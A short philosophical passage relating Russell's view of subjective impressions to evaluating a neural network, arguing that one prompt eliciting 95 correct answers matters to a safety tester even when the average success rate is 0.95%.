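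Russell thought the subjective parts of an impression were as real as the objective ones, and less important only because they point to nothing beyond themselves. The 95 correct answers do point to something beyond the prompt, a calculation that the network can carry out. They are also objective in one respect, because anyone who repeats the test with that prompt should get about the same result. A company whose customers will write their own prompts still has good reason to care more about the average of 0.95%, but a safety tester can't ignore the one successful prompt.
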